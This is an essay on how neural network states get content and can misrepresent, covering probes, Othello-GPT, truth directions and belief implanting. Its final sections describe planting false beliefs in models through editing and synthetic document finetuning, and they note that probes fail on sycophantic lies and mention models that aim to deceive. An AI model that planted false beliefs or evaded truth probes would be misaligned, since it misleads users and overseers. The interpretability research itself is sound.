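Suppose a company uses the same weights for a quiz assistant and a phone keyboard, and someone types "Bulls are angered by" into each. Both networks have the same activations and rank "red" first. On the deployment account, the bull state is wrong in the quiz assistant but correct in the keyboard. If the company ran the calculation once and sent the result to both products, a single pattern of activations would have two contents at once.

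We already accept that whether a simple instrument's reading is correct can depend on how it is used. A barometer measures air pressure, and because pressure falls with height, a climber can use one as an altimeter. If a storm lowers the pressure at sea level, the reading will be correct for pressure but wrong for height. The instrument works the same way whichever the owner wants to know, so the same reading can mislead someone checking the height but not someone checking the weather.

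The deployment account leaves out what a device or model responds to regardless of its use. A climber who uses a barometer as an altimeter needs to know that the needle responds to pressure to understand why it goes wrong in a storm. Similarly, an engineer who moves a model from keyboards to quizzes needs to know that its states follow what people write to predict that it will go wrong where popular belief is wrong. The paper on deployment functions presents its account as a better fit for interpretability research, which tries to predict and fix such failures. Deployment determines what counts as a failure, but the engineer also needs a description that stays the same when the purpose changes. The information that the states carry may provide one. If so, it is acceptable for their content to change with their use, as long as nobody concludes that the network itself has become better at tracking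 bulls.

A historical theorist might hope for one content that covers all the uses. Papineau discusses an imaginary species, the kimu, whose only enemies, the snorf, hunt them in the valleys at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu approach anything red, so they climb the hills to watch the sunrise and escape the snorf. On a theory like Millikan's, the state that red things cause in a kimu means "free of snorf", even though a kimu would also approach a crowd of snorf with a red flag planted in it. Many people think the state should mean "red". Papineau replies that it would mean something like that if the kimu also used it for other purposes, such as finding apples, because its content would then have to explain success at all of them.

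The bull state can't be treated this way, because no single condition explains success in both products. The keyboard succeeds when "red" is what people write, and the quiz assistant when red is what angers bulls. On the historical accounts, the state has one content, which depends on how the developers trained it and stays the same when the company launches a new product. This makes the two products easier to compare, but it means the quiz assistant's false answer might come from a state that correctly represents what people write.

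Even for Coelho Mollo and Millière, contents can change while the weights stay the same, because they suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. A prompt that corrects five popular myths and then asks about bulls requires a true answer, whereas a prompt that lists five myths and asks for a sixth does not. But the activations will also differ between these prompts, and only the deployment account allows the same activations to have two different contents.

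The deployment account also has to handle disagreement about what a system is for. A company might sell its quiz assistant "for entertainment only" while users rely on it for facts. Because the definition includes what users do with a system, the assistant still has the function of answering factual questions, and its wrong answers still count as errors even if the company announces a less demanding purpose. Someone else may use the assistant to collect popular myths. For her, the bull state is not in error, which seems harmless because she was looking for a popular belief.

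These functions depend on people's intentions, which already have content. The account therefore can't explain how content arises, which Millikan and Papineau hope to explain. Nor can it show, as Coelho Mollo and Millière aim to, that a model's states have content independently of how people interpret them. It can easily handle the file of random numbers that matches a trained model, because the states of that network acquire contents as soon as someone uses it for a purpose.

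Intentions alone do not give a system's parts their functions, though. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions and every answer it gives is false. The chatbot still has the function of answering them, because the company deployed it to do that, and its English sentences are false by that standard. But a part gets its function by contributing to the function of the whole, and no part of this chatbot has contributed to a correct answer. Its internal states would then have no deployment functions, and so no contents that could be false.

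## Tests for internal representations: information, use and the possibility of error

To find out whether part of a chatbot has ever contributed to a correct answer, researchers have to look inside the network. They usually begin with a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, counts probes among the field's most widely used tools. On its own, though, a successful probe is weak evidence. Chalmers mentions the objection that correlations are easy to find, and a powerful enough probe can perform computations that the network never performs. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but only a complex decoder could extract it. A probe that complex would be recognising the objects itself.

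### Harding's three criteria

Suppose the language model BERT is trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding uses this invented case to ask what would have to be true of a network for such an explanation to be correct.

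Her answer needs some notation. A task D is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. For an input s, such as a sentence, h(s) is the vector of activations at some chosen place in the network. The pattern h(D) is the set of these vectors for all the inputs in D. Z is a property of the inputs, such as a word's part of speech. The pattern h(D) represents Z if it meets three criteria:

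- Information: h(D) bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses the information that h(D) bears about Z to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z with respect to an input s in D.

Many philosophers already accept similar criteria, and Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. Her main contribution is a way to test each one.

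To test whether activations carry information about Z, researchers train a probe to predict Z from them and measure its average loss on new inputs. If the loss is low enough, the mutual information between the activations and Z must be above some minimum.

To test whether a network uses information, researchers have to change its activations. Nobody knows how BERT's later layers extract a word's part of speech, if they do, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The intervention must make every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in, such as a small linear one, less certain about the part of speech. For example, moving a probe from 95 per cent "noun" and 5 per cent "verb" to 50 per cent each raises its uncertainty from about 0.29 bits to 1 bit. If the intervention also makes the network's output worse in the expected way, the network was using the information.

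For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it relies on information about whether the subject is singular, erasing that information should move both probabilities towards 50 per cent. A change to 99 per cent for "was" and 1 per cent for "were" might also make the output worse, but it would not show that the model had been using information about grammatical number.

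The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. One vector can carry information about several properties, so an attempt to erase whether "man" is singular might also scramble the information about which noun the verb goes with. That damage, rather than the intended erasure, would then make the output worse.

The test for misrepresentation changes BERT's activations so that the probes' predictions move closer to the truth. Harding measures their distance from the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the word is certainly a noun, this equals −ln g(noun), where g(noun) is the probability that the probe gives to "noun". If the intervention raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the divergence falls from about 1.61 to 0.11. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, its original activations misrepresented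 "waltzes". If they had carried no information about parts of speech, they would not have represented the word's part of speech at all, correctly or incorrectly.

This test may be too easy to pass. Suppose the probes already gave "noun" a probability of 0.7, and raising this to 0.99 improves the output. By Harding's definition, the original activations misrepresented the word, although they seem uncertain rather than wrong. One could fix this by also requiring that the probes favour a false label before the intervention.

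Researchers need labels to train the probe, and they need to know that "waltzes" is a noun to correct the activations. But they don't need to know the correct label to measure how much information a new vector bears. On Harding's definition, the amount of information a single vector bears, relative to a probe, depends only on how certain the probe's prediction is, so a vector that leads to a false prediction bears as much information as one that leads to an equally confident true prediction.

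Harding stipulates the task, and whether a state counts as misrepresenting something can depend on that choice. In the classifier example, state R fires for dogs and also for foxes at dusk. If the task is to name the animal, changing R's reading from "dog" to "fox" for a fox at dusk improves the output, so R misrepresented the fox. If the task is to pick out pictures that look like dogs, the same change makes the output worse. The criteria can therefore show that an activation is in error relative to a task, but they don't determine which task gives the network's states their content.

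Nobody can try every probe or control for every other property, so Harding suggests training several probes and controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations. The closer an experiment comes to the ideal test, the more strongly it supports a claim about representation.

### Yetman's four conditions and the highway map

Yetman keeps the ideas of information and use but drops misrepresentation. On his account, an internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if four conditions hold:

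- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: S can exploit the information that R carries about z.
- Behaviour: exploiting this information enables S's robust z-related behaviour.
- Role: R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

The conditions together are enough for representation, but Yetman leaves open whether each is necessary. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. R plays a mechanistic role if it is one of the causes in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Someone who could use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk could not exploit its information about the streets. Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't tie representation to a particular task, because a map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other.

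Researchers can test these conditions with similar tools. If a small probe can decode the information, the larger network can presumably do so too. If the network uses R, changing R should change the behaviour related to z. But R may have played a role even if nothing changes, because neural networks often have backups that can produce the same behaviour without it.

Harding's test for representation includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that a mostly false representation can support reliable success, and a true one can support reliable failure. A driver who stays on Toronto's highways does as well with a map that is right only about those highways as with a perfect map, while someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round keeps going wrong. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation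 explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation need not mention error.

The maps show that accuracy alone doesn't explain performance, but Harding can accept this. She says that an incorrect representation typically, but not always, makes performance worse, and her criterion requires only that error be possible. The problem with the second map also fits what Baker and colleagues call "misuse", where the information is there but the system uses it wrongly. They apply the term to the person whose glasses flip the image.

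Neither map example shows that error is irrelevant to having content. The first map is wrong about the side streets only because it represents them. If the lines drawn for those streets meant nothing, the map would be incomplete rather than false. Its errors also explain what would happen if the driver left the highway. The second driver can misuse an accurate map only because what it represents doesn't depend on where she ends up.

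The side streets on a paper map get their content from the mapmakers, but inside a network that content would have to come from somewhere else. Suppose a network has a map-like pattern of activations that matches the highways but is scrambled everywhere else, and the network only plans highway routes. The scrambled part may carry no information about the side streets, and it plays no role in the network's behaviour. Yetman's conditions give no reason to say that it represents the side streets wrongly rather than not at all. One possible reason is that a single rule pairs points in the pattern with places along all the highways and can be extended to the other points. Millikan's theory gives content to a beaver's splash in a new pond in the same way.

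Yetman's conditions also seem to allow too many contents. The classifier's state R carries information about dogs and even more about "dog or fox at dusk", and it may well play a role in behaviour related to both. This is not an objection to Yetman's project, because he doesn't claim to explain what determines a representation's content. But without asking when R would be wrong, researchers may be able to show that it represents something, but they can't show that it means "dog" rather than "dog or fox at dusk".

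Yetman also argues that knowledge is a kind of representation that can never be false. Nobody can know that Paris is in Germany, for example. But this is because we call a belief knowledge only when it is true. The content of that belief still has a truth condition that the world could fail to meet, so someone who knows that Paris is in France has a belief that would be false if Paris were somewhere else.

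### A network that almost follows a simple algorithm

Even when researchers know what role a state plays, they may not be able to say whether it is in error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a test that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to judge whether the two pairs have the same relation, meaning that both match or neither does. A simple algorithm solves it with three variables. B₁ is 1 if the shapes match, B₂ is 1 if the faces have the same expression, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. Each variable is otherwise 0.

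A network implements this algorithm if we can match its parts with the algorithm's variables so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable. Geiger and colleagues write this condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. "Run" gives the values that result, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Suppose both faces are smiling and we force the part that matches B₂ from 1 to 0. The network must then give the answer that the algorithm gives when B₂ is 0. If this works for all such changes, the part has the same causal role as B₂. Assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content, this is a reason to say that the part represents whether the faces have the same expression.

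Now suppose the match is not quite perfect. The test uses ten shapes and ten faces, each with a different expression, which gives 100 ordered pairs of each and 10,000 possible questions. For one pair of different faces, the network enters the state it otherwise enters only when the faces match. It therefore gets all 100 questions with that pair wrong, and the algorithm predicts 99 per cent of its answers. Geiger and colleagues think it is natural to say that a network like this misrepresents the two faces as the same, and that this helps explain its wrong answers.

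But a slightly different algorithm predicts all 10,000 answers. It replaces B₂ with a variable that is 1 if the faces match or if they are the exceptional pair. Strictly speaking, the network implements this second algorithm. If the network's state means what the new variable means, the state was never wrong, which is the disjunction problem again. So an intermediate state can misrepresent only if there is some reason to prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits the network less well.

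Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The larger system that contains the network might treat the wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them, so that the simple algorithm is an ideal that the network moves towards. Or simple algorithms might better predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child who passes the test with faces can also tell "up" arrows from "down" arrows, we can use the simple algorithm to predict that she will pass with arrows too. If she failed, we would conclude that her internal state didn't represent sameness in general, but at most sameness within some limited range.

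The pattern of the exceptions seems to matter more than their number. Suppose a network classifies two faces as matching when they differ only in their eyebrows. If it does the same with every new pair that differs only in the eyebrows, its state probably means that the faces match apart from their eyebrows. The state is then correct, although the network's answers are still wrong by the standard of the test. If the network classifies the new pairs correctly, the first pair is an isolated exception, and it is more reasonable to call the state a misrepresentation.

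This reasoning assumes some limit on how researchers may match a network with an algorithm. In an earlier experiment, Geiger and others (2024) found that a trained network implemented the algorithm for shapes and faces, but only after they rotated its activations, because the information about each variable was spread across many units. Rotation is a modest change, but Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that without any limit on the matching, and under fairly weak assumptions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task that is small enough to fit in the network. The same state could then stand for a step in any of these algorithms.

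Geiger and colleagues accept this as a result about implementation, but they deny that every such match gives a good explanation. A good explanation should also help predict what happens in untested cases. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables inside models with linear translations, a family that includes rotations. These variables helped predict how the models would handle variations on a task, such as a question about prices that switches from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

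### Othello-GPT

In the best-known experiment of this kind, first reported in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on millions of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules.

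According to Yetman, 99.99 per cent of the network's moves were legal. To check whether it had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it without a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games. When they tested it on games from the whole tree, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal, which a table of memorised moves could not have achieved.

The probes were also very accurate. Goldstein and Levinstein give their error rate as 1.7 per cent, or about one square per board. But they point out that this doesn't prove that the network represents the board. The moves determine where every disc is, so a probe that learned the rules of Othello could in principle recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it.

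Li and colleagues had trained their probes to label each square "black", "white" or "empty", and only non-linear probes succeeded. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead labelled squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then worked, which makes it less likely that the probes were calculating the board state themselves. Linear probes probably failed on colour because the network plays both sides, so a black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. If the activations encode ownership and whose turn it is separately, a linear probe can't combine the two to get the colour.

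The choice of labels also affects what counts as an error. If the activations for "mine" meant "black" and those for "yours" meant "white", the network would represent every disc correctly on black's turns and incorrectly on white's. Nobody interprets the network this way, because the labels "mine" and "yours" describe the activations more simply and explain the moves better.

Nanda and colleagues then changed the activations by adding a vector that flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", or the reverse, and the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Suppose it is black's turn and there is a white disc on e4. After the intervention, the activations encode e4 as "mine", and the network predicts a move that would be legal only if the disc on e4 were black. This effect on the predicted move is evidence that the activations represent e4 as black's, which is false because the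 moves so far have left a white disc there. Like Cummins's chess program, the network is applying a representation of one position to another. The target is the position that the listed moves produce, so no physical board is needed.

Here the researchers created the error themselves. When the network makes one of its rare illegal moves unaided, it could have represented the board wrongly or made a mistake in using a correct representation. Harding's test could help distinguish these causes. If a probe's reading of a square differs from the true board, and correcting the representation of that square makes the move legal, the network misrepresented the square. If the probes' readings match the whole board, later layers probably misused the information. If a probe's reading differs from the true board but the move is legal, the probe may have misread the activations, or the square may not matter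 to the move.

Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the network often computes its move before it computes the board state. Yetman thinks this is probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. A false board state at that stage might do no harm, because the network may not use it to choose the move.

### Labelling a feature by its inputs or by its effects

The Othello researchers knew what they were looking for, but researchers studying a large language model often have to find the representations first and then work out what they represent. In one method, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into many separate features. They can then label a feature by the texts that activate it most strongly, or by how the model's output changes when they amplify it.

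Sometimes the two labels agree. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held it at ten times its original value, the model's responses mentioned the bridge where they otherwise would not have, and even identified the model as the bridge. When they amplified a feature for brain sciences, the model's answer to a question about the most interesting science changed from physics to neuroscience.

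More recent work has found that the labels often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, amplified features and found that labels based on activating texts often failed to describe a feature's effect on the output. Labels based on those effects did better, and combining both kinds worked best overall. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features on how well they captured patterns in the input and how clearly they affected the output, and found that few scored highly on both.

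Whether a feature's activation counts as an error can depend on which label researchers give the feature. Imagine a feature that is active on texts that mention medicines, and that makes the model advise seeing a doctor when researchers amplify it. Suppose it becomes active on a passage in a novel that describes medicines in a pharmacy window. The activation is correct if the feature means that the text mentions a medicine, but false if it means that the reader needs a doctor.

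A content-based account favours the first reading, because the feature carries information about medicines. A use-based account favours the second. Harding's methods start from information, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* notes that other theories of content may suggest different methods. But Harding and Yetman both ask whether the system uses that information too. If removing the feature doesn't change the model's output, they have no evidence that it represents medicines, at least until researchers have checked whether other parts of the model compensate for the removal. Baker and colleagues describe a looser sense of "representation", common in machine learning, in which carrying the information is enough.

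Amplifying a feature to ten times its normal value may produce effects that the feature never has in ordinary use. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that when frogs snap at cardboard worms in experiments, the unnatural stimulus might trigger a different mechanism than natural prey does.

Reliably labeling a feature's effect doesn't yet specify the feature's content. On Papineau's account, the vervets' call means that there is an eagle, not that they look up. The label "advise seeing a doctor" describes only what the model does, and a use-based theorist still has to say when doing it is right. The feature may also work more like an instruction than a statement. Yetman's account covers only states that are supposed to fit the world, not states that the world is supposed to fit, such as desires. An instruction to recommend a doctor couldn't be false, though it could be a bad one for a reader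 of the novel.

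## Whether attributing content requires assuming that most of it is true

The researchers who probed Othello-GPT had reason to trust their probes because the readings mostly matched the real board. Donald Davidson, the philosopher who imagined Swampman, argued that anyone who interprets a speaker has to rely on a similar match. In 1973 he described what he called radical interpretation, in which an interpreter tries to understand a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language from behaviour alone.

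Suppose the speaker says "sula" whenever it rains. The obvious guess is that "sula" means "it's raining". But if the speaker believes that rain is the tears of a god, "sula" might mean "a god is crying". The interpreter could choose between these guesses if she knew what the speaker believed, but to find that out she first has to understand what the speaker says. Davidson's argument starts from this circle:

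1. Behaviour shows at most which sentences a speaker holds true, and when.
2. A speaker holds a sentence true because of what it means and what she believes.
3. An interpreter can't discover the meanings before the beliefs, or the beliefs before the meanings, so she has to work them out together.
4. She can do this only by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true.
5. She can therefore make sense of a false belief only against a background of true ones.

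Step 4 is the principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that it applies only to certain kinds of questions. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining or there are chairs in the room, but not about monetary policy or quantum computing. The speaker can therefore still have many false beliefs about economics.

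Step 5 concerns what a belief is about, not only how hard errors are to spot. Someone who thinks that red angers bulls is wrong, but her belief is still about bulls because she also knows that they are large animals with horns. If she thought that "bulls" were small, grew on trees and tasted sweet, we would have more reason to think that she was talking about a kind of fruit.

The argument for charity could be about the evidence that interpreters need, or about what it is to have beliefs. An archaeologist deciphering clay tablets may assume that their records of harvests are mostly accurate because she has no other way to begin. If the scribes understated every harvest to avoid taxes, she may misread the numerals, but the tablets still meant what the scribes and the tax collectors took them to mean. If charity is only a rule about evidence, a speaker's beliefs could be mostly false, although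 an interpreter might never find out.

If charity is part of what content is, a speaker's beliefs can't be mostly false, because she believes whatever the best interpretation attributes to her, and no interpretation that makes her mostly wrong could be the best. The five steps don't establish this without another premise, that only what an interpreter could learn from behaviour gives beliefs their content. That premise is false on causal and historical theories. On a theory like Millikan's, for example, the vervets' call means "eagle" even if most of the calls are false alarms.

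An interpreter also has only her own opinions to go on, so charity might lead her to beliefs that she shares with the speaker but that aren't true. Davidson later replied that even an interpreter who knew everything about the world would have to use the same method, and so would find the speaker mostly right. But this interpreter would need charity only if she couldn't work out what the speaker believes from other facts, such as facts about history, and whether she could is the point in dispute.

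Even the word "most" is hard to apply. Chalmers notes that anyone who believes one thing arguably believes infinitely many others, since a person who believes that Paris is in France is disposed to accept "Paris is in France or Q" for any Q. So Davidson can't mean a simple count of true and false beliefs.

### Reasonable errors and knowledge

In a 1974 reply to Davidson, David Lewis imagined having to work out the beliefs, desires and language of a man called Karl from complete knowledge of Karl as a physical system. In Lewis's version of charity, we try to interpret Karl as reasonable rather than right. As Herrmann and Levinstein quote him, we should attribute to Karl even "those errors which we think we would have made" with his evidence and training.

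Suppose every clock in Karl's house is an hour fast. At 11 o'clock he looks at one and says "It's noon." If we only wanted to make this remark true, we could take his word "noon" to mean 11 o'clock. On Lewis's rule, Karl does mean noon and is wrong, because we would have made the same mistake in that house. Davidson could reach the same result if Karl also said true things about noon, for example that the sun is highest then. But Lewis's rule doesn't depend on Karl being right about much, and if all his evidence were misleading, we would use it to attribute mostly false beliefs to him.

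The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposes that interpreters should attribute as much knowledge as possible. Cappelen and Dever explain this with the case of Alex, who thinks he can tell people's characters from their faces. Alex looks at Bea and decides that she is, say, honest, brave and generous. He also believes that she is in front of him. Bea has none of those three qualities, but Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, has them all. Three of Alex's four beliefs are therefore true if his word "she" refers to Ceres, but only one is true if it refers to Bea.

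Yet Alex is obviously talking about Bea. Williamson's principle gives this result because Alex can see Bea, and so knows that she is in front of him. If he were talking about Ceres, his three true beliefs would be lucky guesses, and he would know nothing. The principle tends to agree with causal theories, because perception and other sources of knowledge causally connect people to what they know about.

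Cappelen and Dever favour whichever theory of content gives the most knowledge to the interpreter, rather than to the system being interpreted, because people attribute contents to AI systems in order to learn things themselves. They use this principle to choose a general theory of how systems such as SmartCredit get their contents, rather than to interpret individual outputs.

This matters for systems that are reliably wrong, such as a chatbot that always replaces the right country with the next one in the alphabet and so prints "Paris is in Gabon". Someone who knows the rule can learn where Paris is either by taking "Gabon" to mean France or by taking the sentence literally and correcting it. She learns the same geography from this chatbot either way. But a theory on which English words keep their public meanings would also help her interpret every other chatbot and understand readers who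 don't know the rule. So the reading that gives an interpreter more knowledge overall can be one on which all the chatbot's answers are false.

### When the interpreter can see inside

According to Chalmers, Davidson and Lewis differ partly over what an interpreter may use. Davidson allowed only behaviour, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts. Lewis conceded that nobody could carry out his project in practice, because nobody has complete knowledge of a person's brain. An artificial network makes a third version possible, in which the interpreter starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and from relevant facts about its environment.

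Chalmers imagines a system that would use these facts to log another system's thoughts. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, a judgment that a certain move will win with a probability of 0.8, and then a goal of making that move. The log must include the attitude as well as the content, because a program may represent the same outcome as a fact, a goal or a supposition.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to what language models believe. Goldstein and Levinstein consider interpretationism, the tradition that attributes to a system the beliefs and desires that best explain what it does. They ask whether language models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals, and find the evidence suggestive in games but inconclusive overall.

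Economists can find out what a person believes by offering money. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of paying someone according to the Brier score. If she announces a probability x for a claim, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone who is 70 per cent confident expects 79 cents if she announces 0.7 but only 70 cents if she claims to be certain, and she expects the most by announcing her actual confidence. A language model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the model for a mark of truth, which would distinguish claims the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

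Access to a network's internals undermines step 1 of Davidson's argument, because it gives an interpreter evidence beyond behaviour. But researchers can still make an assumption like charity when they train a probe, because they label its training examples with the actual facts. If Othello-GPT had represented most boards wrongly, with no pattern to the errors, probes trained on the real boards would have failed. The researchers might then have concluded that it had no representation of the board, rather than a false one.

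### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for an internal state to count as a belief. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Must researchers know which claims are true to test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model ought to have true beliefs | Yes |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rewording | No |
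| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across subjects | Usually, for each subject |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as a belief, in producing its output | Usually, to tell whether a change improves the output |

Researchers can test coherence even on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A coherent model that assigns a probability above one half to the number being even must assign a probability below one half to its being odd. Coherence also applies to combinations of claims, so a method that can read off the model's belief that Paris is in France and its belief that Proust was French should also work for the claim that both are true.

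Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing whether a model uses a belief by changing the internal state that represents it. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella out in the rain. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the belief. But in real models, the effect of a belief can be hard to predict because it depends on what else the model is doing. For example, a model that aims to deceive also benefits from true beliefs, but it uses them to produce false answers.

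The accuracy standard resembles Davidson's principle of charity, but Herrmann and Levinstein give a practical reason for it. Language models perform well at many tasks, and true beliefs should help explain why. If a model's supposed beliefs were mostly false and this made no difference to its performance, calling them beliefs wouldn't help us understand the model. Yetman's highway map showed that success requires accuracy only in what a system relies on. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard allows for this, since it doesn't require accuracy about everything.

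They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, which would be closer to Lewis's rule. They admit this may be more attractive philosophically, because whoever controls a model's training data could trick it into terrible beliefs. But it is much harder to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading most of the good writing on the internet than to check whether a statement about cities is true. They also think reasonable beliefs explain success less well than true ones. They make an exception for models trained on specially written text, which might form beliefs that are reasonable but not at all accurate.

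Accuracy can't be tested on questions without a settled answer. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include whether people have free will, whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct and whether most people would benefit from multivitamins. People often most want to know what a model believes about questions like these. To find out, researchers have to develop a method on settled questions and hope that it also works on unsettled ones, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity.

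All this work simplifies Davidson's problem. Researchers give a model English sentences, take their meanings for granted and look only for signs of belief. This approach works if the sentences have their public meanings inside the model too. If the model's internal state for "Paris" stood for something else, even a perfect truth probe wouldn't reveal it.

### The search for a truth probe

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on a set of common facts. Herrmann and Levinstein then noticed that none of the statements contained "not". When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method, even for probes trained on some other negated sentences.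 Guessing would score about 50 per cent if half the statements were true.

The probes had evidently learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original statements. They might, for example, have detected whether a sentence's main terms are associated with each other, as "Paris" and "capital of France" are even in the false sentence "Paris is not the capital of France."

Researchers can easily add negated sentences, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Nearly every true statement in a usable test set is also easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe it. The statement that red angers bulls could help, because it is widely believed and false. But if a probe classifies it as true, the probe may be detecting popular belief, or it may be correctly detecting that the model shares the mistake. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because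 the classification is an error by that measure in both cases.

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) avoided labels altogether by using coherence. Their method takes the same question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make this loss small:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises a probe if the probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second penalises low confidence. A probe that assigns 0.5 to both answers has a loss of 0.25, while one that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

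A probe that assigns 0.1 and 0.9 also has a loss of 0.01, so coherence can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Someone has to determine which it is, for instance by checking the probe against a few known answers, and this amounts to assuming that the model is mostly right about them.

Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method also failed on negated sentences. They argue that too many things besides a model's beliefs are coherent, including what most Westerners believe and what is true in some imaginary world. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023.

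*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) helps to explain the failure with negation. It trained probes on simple factual statements and measured how often they ranked a true statement above a false one. On statements without "not", the probes were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions, probes in layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. This may be because the early layers register which words belong together, and the model takes account of "not" only later.

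A score of 0 is very different from a score of 0.5, because anyone who knew the probe was reversed could flip its answers and be right every time. By Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard, however, a direction that reverses between subjects counts as two ways of reading the model, and researchers would have to know in advance which one to use.

It is less clear how well truth probes work across subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally failed on others, and concluded that models have no universal direction for truth. But in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

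*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. It tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and on several kinds of lying. Probes trained on one domain worked in most others, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. The paper concludes that some truth directions in models are general and others are specific to a domain. A suitable measure of the angle between two probes' directions almost perfectly predicted how well one would work in the other's domain.

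So a general truth probe may exist, but finding it seems to require labelled examples from many domains. Nobody can yet supply labels for claims about free will or Keynesian economics. A general probe might still work on those claims, but researchers would have no answers to check it against.

### Implanting false facts

Researchers can also make a model believe something false and test whether their methods detect it. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a small part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. According to Chalmers, the edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The model seemed to have acquired only some of the dispositions that go with a belief.

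Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this kind of editing with two other methods. The first was to assert the falsehood in the prompt, using the best of 20 prompts written to be as convincing as possible. The second was synthetic document finetuning, in which another model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the falsehood as true, and the target model trains on them. For each falsehood, they used 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

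They implanted 24 falsehoods, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For example, they taught a model that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The answers should differ if the model really believes bakers use hotter ovens.

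The prompted and finetuned models usually applied the falsehoods in tasks like these, while the edited ones mostly didn't. The prompted models abandoned the falsehoods when challenged, but the finetuned models mostly kept their false beliefs, even when the researchers told them they had just been trained on something false or when another model argued against those beliefs over four turns. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Models held the most implausible falsehoods less firmly. For example, a model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems could still identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

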